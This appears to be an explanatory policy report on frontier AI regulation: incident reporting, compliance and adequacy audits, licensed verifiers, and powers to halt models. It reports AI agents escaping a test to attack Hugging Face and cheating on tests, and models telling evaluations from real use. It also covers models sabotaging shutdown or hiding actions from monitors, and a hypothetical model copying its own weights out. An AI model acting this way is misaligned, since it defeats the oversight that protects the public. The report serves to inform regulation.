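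In California, developers and members of the public can file incident reports through a secure portal. The portal is linked from *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) web page hosted by the state's cybersecurity centre. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have sent reports to the Attorney General, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under the final law, Cal OES receives the reports and decides whether to pass them on, while the Attorney General brings the cases.

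The office won't learn much from the form itself. A Californian report has to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list what an official would want to know after an attack like the one on Hugging Face:

- how strong the test environment was, and what instructions and incentives the agents had
- how the models' safeguards differed from those on public versions
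- how long the developer took to detect and stop the incident
- whether it had seen similar behaviour before
- when it plans to restart the tests, and with which new precautions

They argue that agencies need authority to require more detail, and power to investigate when the extra detail is not enough. The FRONTIER Act grants the authority to require more detail in incident reports, since the Under Secretary can add to their required contents by regulation.

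More detail could slow the first warning, because a company still containing an incident can't answer all these questions. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first and a full report later. The European code already works roughly this way, with an initial report, regular updates and a final report. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, reached a similar conclusion after the Medicare breach. He told the inquiry "that it is better to inform, even with partial information".

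Under the federal bill, a developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The bill doesn't clearly require the developer to tell the Commerce Department within that time as well, although the Secretary of Commerce would have the power to suspend the model.

### Near misses: the lesson from aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

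The US government responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others describe mistakes and close calls in confidence, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which punishes violations, doesn't run the system. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

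The system has collected more than two million reports and regularly alerts the industry to hazards. It is harder to say how many crashes it has prevented, because better aircraft, training and air traffic control also helped make flying much safer over the same decades. NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is.

AI developers have less reason to be candid. SB 53 requires them to report almost no near misses, and the FRONTIER Act, which would require them to report some, offers no comparable protection. The Act's reporting section limits who in the Commerce Department may read a report, but also lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and sue over violations of the section. California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives other companies a reason not to report their own losses of control voluntarily.

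Full immunity would be too generous, since a developer could escape the consequences of recklessness by reporting it. A narrower rule might stop officials from basing a penalty on a report while leaving them free to act on evidence from elsewhere. Congress included a protection of this kind in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which will require operators of important infrastructure to report major cyberattacks within 72 hours. Anonymity, aviation's other protection, would be hard to copy because so few companies build frontier models that readers could often guess which one a report described.

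### Telling the people at risk

Better measurements exist for laws that make companies tell customers about stolen personal data. In a 2011 study, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared US states before and after they adopted such laws, and found that identity theft caused by data breaches fell by about 6% on average. This modest effect came from a duty to tell customers, which current US frontier AI laws lack. A customer who learns of a breach can cancel a card or change a password, but a report to a state emergency office protects a victim only if the office passes the warning on.

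A reporting system can take years to start. The 2022 cybersecurity law left the details to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which was due to finish its rules in October 2025 but postponed them to May 2026. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to open a reporting channel.

### Reporting flaws before they cause incidents

Some federal proposals would have collected reports of AI flaws and incidents without requiring companies to submit them. Representative Deborah Ross's 2024 AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology add flaws in AI systems to the National Vulnerability Database, the government's public catalogue of software weaknesses. The agency would also have studied whether the country needed voluntary incident reporting. A Senate bill introduced the same year by Mark Warner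 and Thom Tillis proposed a voluntary database of AI incidents, including near misses. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended.

People can report a flaw before it harms anyone, and in ordinary software the report often leads to a repair. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI told the software company JFrog about weaknesses that OpenAI's agents had exploited, and the two companies tested the fixes. The agents' tendency to cheat on tests is harder to record in a flaw database. Developers can't correct it with a few lines of code, and another company's model may behave differently in the same test.

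## Independent audits: compliance and adequacy

Safety plans and incident reports depend on what a developer chooses to write down, whereas an auditor can look inside the company. Illinois has passed a law requiring yearly compliance audits of large developers from 2028, and the federal FRONTIER Act would require them nationally. The bill would also require an adequacy assessment for the largest companies, to determine whether the safety plan itself is good enough.

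### A poor plan, audited twice

Under SB 53, a developer could adopt a plan that clears a model if, after a one-day review, even one member of an internal panel doubts that it is dangerous. A compliance auditor would read the panel's minutes, interview its members, and confirm that the review lasted a day and that one member doubted the model was dangerous. The auditor would correctly report that the company had followed its plan.

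An adequacy assessor would ask whether one day is enough to bring out a model's abilities, and why one panel member's doubts should override the judgment of the rest. The assessor would probably find the plan too weak to prevent a disaster, even though the company had kept every commitment in it.

A company can also breach its commitments even though its safety measures are adequate. If it promises four weeks of outside testing and stops after three, a compliance auditor has to record a deviation, but an adequacy assessor might find that three weeks were enough.

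Compliance audits are still useful because they catch companies that publish an impressive plan and ignore it. If a company relaxed a safety threshold around the time of a release, an auditor with the internal minutes could also tell whether it changed its plan before departing from it or only afterwards. Under SB 53, outsiders have to guess which happened.

A vague plan is harder to audit. When American accountants vouch for something other than financial statements, their attestation standards allow them to take the job only if the criteria are relevant, objective, measurable and complete. A promise of "such safeguards as management considers appropriate" would probably not meet that test. An auditor who applied the standards strictly might have to refuse the work, but the refusal would at least show that the plan contained no promises anyone could check.

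### Two reviews in one bill

The FRONTIER Act, pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, assigns the two reviews to different examiners.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Large and very large | Very large only |
| Question | Has the developer substantially complied with its own plan? | Do the plan, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
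| Examiner | Any competent outside party without financial ties to the developer | An independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Frequency | Yearly | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Start | One year after enactment | One year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets its licence |

The compliance auditor must explain any material departure from the plan and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the plan have real authority. The developer may pay for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the result. It has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

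The audit covers only the developer's own plan. The auditor does not have to check whether that plan meets the minimum requirements the Under Secretary will set. At a company that is large but not very large, the one-day panel could therefore pass its audit every year until someone in the Commerce Department read the plan and objected.

The bill also awkwardly restricts who may read the full audit report. A developer that redacts the published copy must send the Under Secretary an unredacted one, but the Attorney General, who would bring most of the enforcement cases, can request only the redacted version. Both officials can see IVO reports in full.

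### Licensing the assessors

An applicant for an IVO licence must submit a plan that describes its tests and metrics, how it will keep them up to date, how it will get developers to correct weaknesses, and its staff's technical qualifications. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses are safe enough.

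The bill has private bodies judge adequacy partly because the government lacks the expertise to do so. Yet an official needs much of the same expertise to decide whether an IVO's methods are adequate. The bill lets the Under Secretary set up expert panels to advise on licences, which would help if the panels could find experts who neither work for AI companies nor want to run an IVO.

Most of the independence rules for IVOs have not been written yet. The Under Secretary has 180 days to issue them, and the rules must require IVOs to report their sources of funding and check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. An IVO may hire subcontractors for specialised work, such as testing a model on questions about pathogens, but the subcontractors must follow the same rules and the IVO remains responsible for the result.

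The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was misleading, if it departs from the plan in a way that impairs its work, if it loses its independence, if its methods become obsolete, or if it breaches its legal duties. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards. This last ground does not apply if the IVO shows that it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the failure occurred because the developer did not carry out the remedy.

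That exception encourages IVOs to be open about weaknesses, but it may also encourage them to list too many. An IVO that lists forty possible weaknesses is better protected than one that names only the two that matter, and officials would then have to work out which of the forty matter.

An IVO risks little besides losing its licence. The bill bans knowing misrepresentation by IVOs but sets no fine for it. It also makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would enter a business in which one mistake could bring claims for billions of dollars. But the bill protects even gross negligence, and it removes the threat of lawsuits, which has made accounting firms more careful.

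### What happens after a bad report

Suppose an IVO reports on 1 June that a developer's safeguards against biological misuse are too weak. The report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't suppress it. By 15 June the developer must tell the IVO how it will respond. The IVO has until 22 June to give its opinion on whether that response is adequate, and by 1 July the developer must send the opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

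The developer could reply that it will do nothing. The bill would fine it up to $1 million a day for failing to retain an IVO, denying the IVO access or missing a filing, but the list of violations does not include leaving a weakness uncorrected. One clause requires the Under Secretary to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but it is among the provisions on licensing IVOs, and it is unclear whether it could bind a developer.

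The government can respond more strongly only in an emergency. If an IVO determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then consider an emergency order. The 72 hours start when the IVO makes its determination, so it can deliberate for weeks after the first alarming test result without missing the deadline.

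Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the IVO model and supports the bill, wants Congress to close this gap by giving the government powers to make companies correct known weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The Under Secretary can already order an extra assessment at any time, including one that repeats an IVO's work, but another assessment would not force the developer to act either.

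### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO has to judge whether safeguards are adequate "to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. In the simplest reading, a model passes if

p × L < B

where p is the probability of a catastrophe, L is the loss it would cause and B is the expected benefit.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion of benefits but might help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety rules. At that value, the loss L is $13 trillion, and the model passes if its probability p is below about 0.15%, or 1 in 650. An assessor who estimated p at 0.1% would therefore pass the model, while an estimate of 0.2% would fail it. No existing method can distinguish between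 those two probabilities for an event that has never happened.

By this formula, the same model could pass with a 1.5% chance of killing a million people if it were expected to produce $200 billion of benefits. Under the bill, it doesn't matter whether the people who bear the risk receive the benefits, or whether an existing model already provides most of those benefits.

It also compares total benefits with total risk, which could excuse a developer for omitting cheap safeguards. At a probability of 0.1%, the model in the example has an expected loss of $13 billion and passes. A $5 million filter that halved the probability would reduce the expected loss by $6.5 billion, but the IVO could not call it necessary, because the benefits outweigh the risk without it. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would probably have required the filter.

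Regulators use similar standards elsewhere. The Food and Drug Administration approves a medicine if its benefits outweigh its risks, but it usually has trials on hundreds or thousands of patients that measure both. Nuclear regulators, who also deal with disasters too rare to count, set a ceiling on risk instead. Since 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goal has been that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death, however much electricity it sells.

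Many cases would not need precise numbers. An IVO could easily pass a model that knows little about pathogens and fail one that reliably guides novices through making a weapon. The bill also lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for how IVOs conduct assessments, which could include a ceiling on risk. But two honest IVOs could easily disagree on the hard cases, which are the reason for hiring an expert assessor, and a developer could then hire the more lenient one.

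### From the June draft to the rewrite

The audits were broader in the first version of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which its sponsors released on 4 June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing office in the Commerce Department, would have overseen the auditors with $300 million over three years. The audit rules would then have expired unless Congress renewed them.

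The July bill replaced the centre with the new Under Secretary and required licensed assessors only for the top tier. Under the draft, a company with $600 million in annual revenue and $2 billion of AI spending over three years would have faced licensed assessors twice a year. Under the July text, it needs one audit a year, and the assessor does not need a licence. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists no expiry date for the July rules.

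The 269-page draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and that the House might vote in December on a bill combining the pieces. Instead, Trahan spent November reworking the Act. According to a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues, her version adds audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

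An IVO already has to consider internal use, but a company whose models design their successors could change its methods too quickly for a six-monthly report to stay current. The new audits respond to this weakness, but how they would work depends on the unpublished text.

### Illinois requires audits, California regulates auditors

Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue do not need an auditor until 2028.

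Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that the auditors check compliance. The required safety plan covers much the same topics as California's, and Hunton's account of the law doesn't mention auditors judging whether the plan is strong enough, so the developer with the one-day panel would pass in Illinois too. The duty to publish a plan also begins in January 2028, so the first audit to cover a full year under the law can't be complete before 2029.

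Lawyers differ on whether officials will receive full or redacted reports. Hunton describes redacted reports going to the public, the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) describes the agency and the Attorney General receiving the full reports. If Hunton is right, an official who suspects that a redaction hides a serious failure will need some other power to read the redacted text. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

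California has done almost the reverse. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September, and neither law requires any AI company to have an audit. AB 1405 regulates the people who carry them out. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that from 2029 only auditors on a state register may check AI systems for compliance with state law. They must:

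- have no financial, business or employment interest likely to impair their objectivity
- never evaluate their own earlier work
- keep off the job anyone who was responsible for its subject matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months
- keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years

SB 813 lets the state designate auditors as IVOs, a voluntary higher grade. Companies have a reason to hire one because an audit can help limit their liability in court for harm caused by their AI. This could make audits common without a mandate, but it could also lead companies to shop for favourable audits as legal protection, which makes AB 1405's independence rules more important.

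On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

Eleven days later, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would not be breaking the law. It could still be liable under ordinary consumer law if it kept telling customers that an auditor was checking its work.

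### When the client pays

Outside auditors have checked company accounts for more than a century, and their best-known failures involved payments from the companies they audited. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts, and Andersen itself collapsed in 2002.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. It banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, made the lead partner step aside after five years, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors. Companies still pay for their own audits, and the results are mixed. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that about 46% of the audits they reviewed lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. The inspectors choose many audits that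 look risky, so the figure overstates the failure rate for audits in general, but these failures occurred in a profession with detailed standards and a full-time inspector.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this arrangement for a random group of plants and reported the results in a 2013 paper. For these plants, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and other inspectors repeated some measurements. Auditors under the usual system often reported emissions just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. Those under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and their plants cut pollution.

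The FRONTIER Act includes one part of that design by letting the Under Secretary order a second assessment to validate the first, though the developer still chooses its IVO. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, defends competition between verifiers as the way to keep up with fast-moving technology. But competition rewards verifiers for giving developers what they want, and a developer wants a clean report at least as much as a rigorous one. The threat of losing its licence gives an IVO a reason to be rigorous, but only if officials check IVOs' work often enough to catch a lenient one.

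The small number of clients makes the problem worse. If five companies qualify as very large and four IVOs compete for them, each IVO has one or two clients, and losing one could put it out of business. Revoking an IVO's licence would also be disruptive. After Andersen collapsed, only four large accounting firms remained. When prosecutors caught one of them, KPMG, selling illegal tax shelters in 2005, they settled rather than hold a trial that might have destroyed it. An Under Secretary with two or three working IVOs would face a similar choice.

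### People and access

The most detailed plan for AI audits is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026. They found that outsiders lack reliable ways to check leading developers' safety claims, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer goods, company accounts or food. They proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show how far a reader can trust an audit. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At level 4, they verify continuously, with methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues treat level 1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced, because the methods for the top levels aren't ready.

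On that scale, the FRONTIER Act's IVOs would match the top level in working continuously. But they would rely mostly on material the developer provides, so they could catch a careless company more easily than a dishonest one.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that the supply of auditors has to grow quickly without losing quality. Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and AI companies can pay most of them more than an auditor can. The bill's timetable allows for this shortage, perhaps too generously. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If the first IVO with spare capacity got its licence six months after that, very large developers would not have to hire one until about February 2029. If no IVO qualified, the duty to hire one would never begin. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on the number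 and independence of IVOs, so Congress would learn of any shortage.

Investigators' access can be limited even when a company cooperates. The outside investigators of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had agreed not to examine when the company learned what it knew, one of the most important facts for a regulator. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO must describe in its report any material limit on its access. The compliance auditor is in a weaker position, because a developer may forbid it to take notes or copy documents. Without notes, an auditor would struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes.

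Developers have good reasons for some of these limits, since an auditor's laptop containing security plans would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. Reviewing the most sensitive material on the company's premises would reduce that risk. The bill's rule for IVOs, that security measures must be narrowly tailored, seems a better compromise than the looser rule for compliance auditors.

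### Who should set the standard

Industry objects more to state audit rules than to audits themselves. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance opposed California's two laws because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the group backed the June federal draft, even though it required audits twice a year. OpenAI supported both California laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements.

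The cost of an audit is a more serious objection for some companies than for others. A developer just inside the FRONTIER Act's large tier spends about $333 million a year on AI, so a $3 million audit would add less than 1%. But the developer's annual revenue might be only $17 million, in which case the audit would take 18% of it. Investors who already pay for the computing could presumably afford the audit too.

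There are no agreed standards for frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act tells compliance auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing approaches", which are established for financial accounts but barely exist for AI safety plans. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees the bill's lack of detailed technical standards as a strength, because licensed IVOs can change their methods as models change.

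The risk is that each IVO would then apply its own idea of what is adequate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, gives the July bill qualified support in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) and has also proposed federal minimum standards. These would limit the damage from competition between IVOs, because a one-day review would fail no matter which IVO assessed it, while each IVO could still develop better tests above the minimum. The Under Secretary could set such standards under the July text, but the bill specifies so little about their content that they could be as general as SB 53's ten topics.

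### Do the tests predict behaviour in use?

An adequacy assessor has to predict what a model will do when millions of people, some of them malicious, start using it, whereas a financial auditor mostly checks what has already happened. The prediction is based largely on tests, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked them correctly 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. An assessor who sees good behaviour therefore has to consider that the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test, although the study doesn't show that this happened.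 Newer models may be better at telling tests from real use.

Monitoring a model in real use avoids part of this problem. The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs access for continuous monitoring. If an IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to issue a new report. But if the developer has published the model's weights, neither the developer nor the IVO can monitor the copies other people run.

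## Powers to stop a model

An auditor can report a dangerous model but can't shut it down. Lawmakers have proposed three powers to stop models, which people often treat as one. An emergency order halts a particular model that officials have found dangerous. A shutdown mandate requires developers to keep a working way to turn their models off, even if no one ever uses it. Deployment approval keeps a finished model off the market until it passes the government's tests.

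They differ mainly in who has to prove something, and in what happens when officials do nothing.

| Power | Main US example | Burden of proof | If the government does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Government must show that the model is dangerous | The model keeps running |
| Shutdown mandate | AI Kill Switch Act | Government must show that the developer lacks a working switch | The developer decides when to use the switch |
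| Deployment approval | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, but only in part | Developer must show that the model is safe enough | The model stays unreleased |

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, and all of them lapse on 3 January. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI legislation can't be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

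### The models Commerce took offline

The US government has already stopped two models without any of these bills. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered any foreign person's access to the company's Mythos and Fable models, anywhere in the world, including access by Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic turned off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. About two weeks later Commerce exempted a list of organisations, Tech Policy Press reported. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to MeriTalk's summary of a Congressional Research Service report.

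The Trump administration and Anthropic disagreed about the reason for the export controls. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the new release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the cybersecurity concern was vague and came from a misunderstanding. But he also said the government should have the authority to restrict dangerous technology, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026).

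According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. The legal basis was also uncertain. One question, raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is whether a company has "exported" anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and gets a reply.

On 18 June four House members, including Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, asked the Commerce Department what legal authority and technical evidence supported its export controls on frontier AI (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*). Five weeks later Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act and Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

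### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could block just one group of users or one purpose, or allow use only while certain safeguards are running.

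The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of danger. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. If the Secretary thinks there is no time for that, the order can take effect at once, with a written explanation.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April at the latest. The Secretary may choose the hearing officer, but must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer the information behind it. The provisional order expires on 15 April, after 45 days, unless a final order has replaced it.

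A final order needs a written finding that states its factual basis. The order lasts 90 days, in this case until 14 July if the Secretary issues it on the last possible day. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must lift the order if the risk has passed or the developer has met its conditions.

The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so a developer is unlikely to win just by offering a second expert opinion.

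Each violation of an order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day. A company that earned $20 billion a year from one model would take in about $55 million a day, so it could pay a single daily fine and still profit from disobeying. The criminal penalties are harder to disregard, since anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, faces up to ten years in prison.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Another letter like the one in June would be unenforceable if it relied on that risk. But officials could cite national security or foreign access instead, and the developer would then have to convince a court that imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their real reason.

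### Asking a judge first

Anthropic's draft bill would take the decision to suspend a model away from the Commerce Department. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that even if officials found an imminent risk, they would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend it either.

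Anthropic's draft also covers fewer dangers than the FRONTIER Act. Both bills require a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. In Anthropic's version, as Baker Botts describes it, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes such as extortion that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic's draft would therefore not cover a model that gave expert help with nerve gas unless one of its other grounds applied.

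Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic has an obvious interest in court protection from the department that took its models offline in June, but that doesn't make the argument for a judge wrong, since every other developer would get the same protection.

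The two bills also differ when the evidence is strong enough to support a preliminary determination but not to persuade a judge. The model then stops under the FRONTIER Act but keeps running under Anthropic's draft.

### Withdrawal from the European market

The European Union already has a power of this kind. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can inspect a model, block its access to the market and fine the provider. Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The provider can refuse, but the Commission can then fine it.

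The Commission can act without finding an imminent catastrophe, for example over a breach of the Act's documentation rules. It may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. This process suits a dispute over inadequate testing better than an attack in progress, because the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to decide and the model stays on sale until it does.

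Withdrawing a model from the European market also leaves it running elsewhere. A company with most of its customers in the United States would lose European business but could keep offering the model there.

### A working off switch

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, deals with whether a company can stop its model at all. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, would have 90 days to write a rule requiring companies to be able to:

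- stop a system from producing output
- cut off all users
- suspend a particular account or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. This matters when a hospital or power company depends on the model, because a sudden shutdown could itself cause harm.

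The mandate covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to build, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Unlike SB 1047's shutdown duty, it doesn't explicitly require the company to be able to stop training. The bill also doesn't require anyone to test the switch in advance. Officials check that a shutdown worked only after they have ordered one, so a faulty switch might go unnoticed until then.

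The bill is mainly about the switch, but it would also let Homeland Security order a company to use it once a "covered incident" has occurred. These incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. They also include some that involve no injury, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down or hiding its actions from a monitor. A company that disobeyed an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

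However, none of this applies to events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exemption applied. The better reading is that the exemption ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". Its text is dated 13 July, before the attack became public.

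The two House bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would cancel any other federal power to stop a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless the law granting that power refers to section 8 by name. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't refer to it, so if Congress passed both bills unchanged, Homeland Security might be able to act on damage already done but not on an imminent catastrophe.

### Tests before release

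The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes closest to requiring approval for deployment. The Department of Energy would set up a testing programme within 90 days. Biometric Update reports that any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy its model, even by publishing the weights for free. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

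The bill requires developers to take the test but doesn't say they have to pass. The department would send the developer a report on the risks, and a developer that had cooperated fully could still release the model. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) similarly argues that the bill gives the department no actual oversight power, though the compulsory disclosures amount to regulation in practice. The burden of proving safety would shift to developers only if Congress added a pass mark. The bill prepares for that possibility by requiring the department to propose licensing rules and other permanent oversight within 360 days.

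If models had to reach a pass mark before release, official inaction would start to hurt developers. If the department had 30 models to test and staff for ten, the other 20 would wait. Congress could have models approved automatically if the department didn't decide within, say, 60 days, but an understaffed department would then approve dangerous models by default.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, created a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Agencies use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are covered. An unsigned draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which nothing in the relevant section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing,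 preclearance, or permitting". A developer can therefore ignore a worrying result or never submit the model.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would make review by the National Security Agency compulsory, with penalties for refusing, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

### A dangerous model that never leaves the company

Suppose a very large developer uses a new model only in-house, to write code and help design the next model. Its outside evaluators test the model on 200 simulated tasks, and in nine of them it tries to copy its own weights to an external server. The evaluators conclude that the model is dangerous and could escape the company's control. The model has done nothing like this in its daily work, and it has harmed nobody.

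Under the FRONTIER Act, evaluators who considered a model an imminent danger would have to refer the case to the Secretary, who could then suspend the model's internal use. If the evidence was that the model had escaped in tests, the company would reply that the escapes were simulated and that its real servers block such transfers. As a compromise, the Secretary could order the company to disconnect the model from the internet and block its access to the next model's code. But the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to respond to a referral, and the model could stay in use in the meantime.

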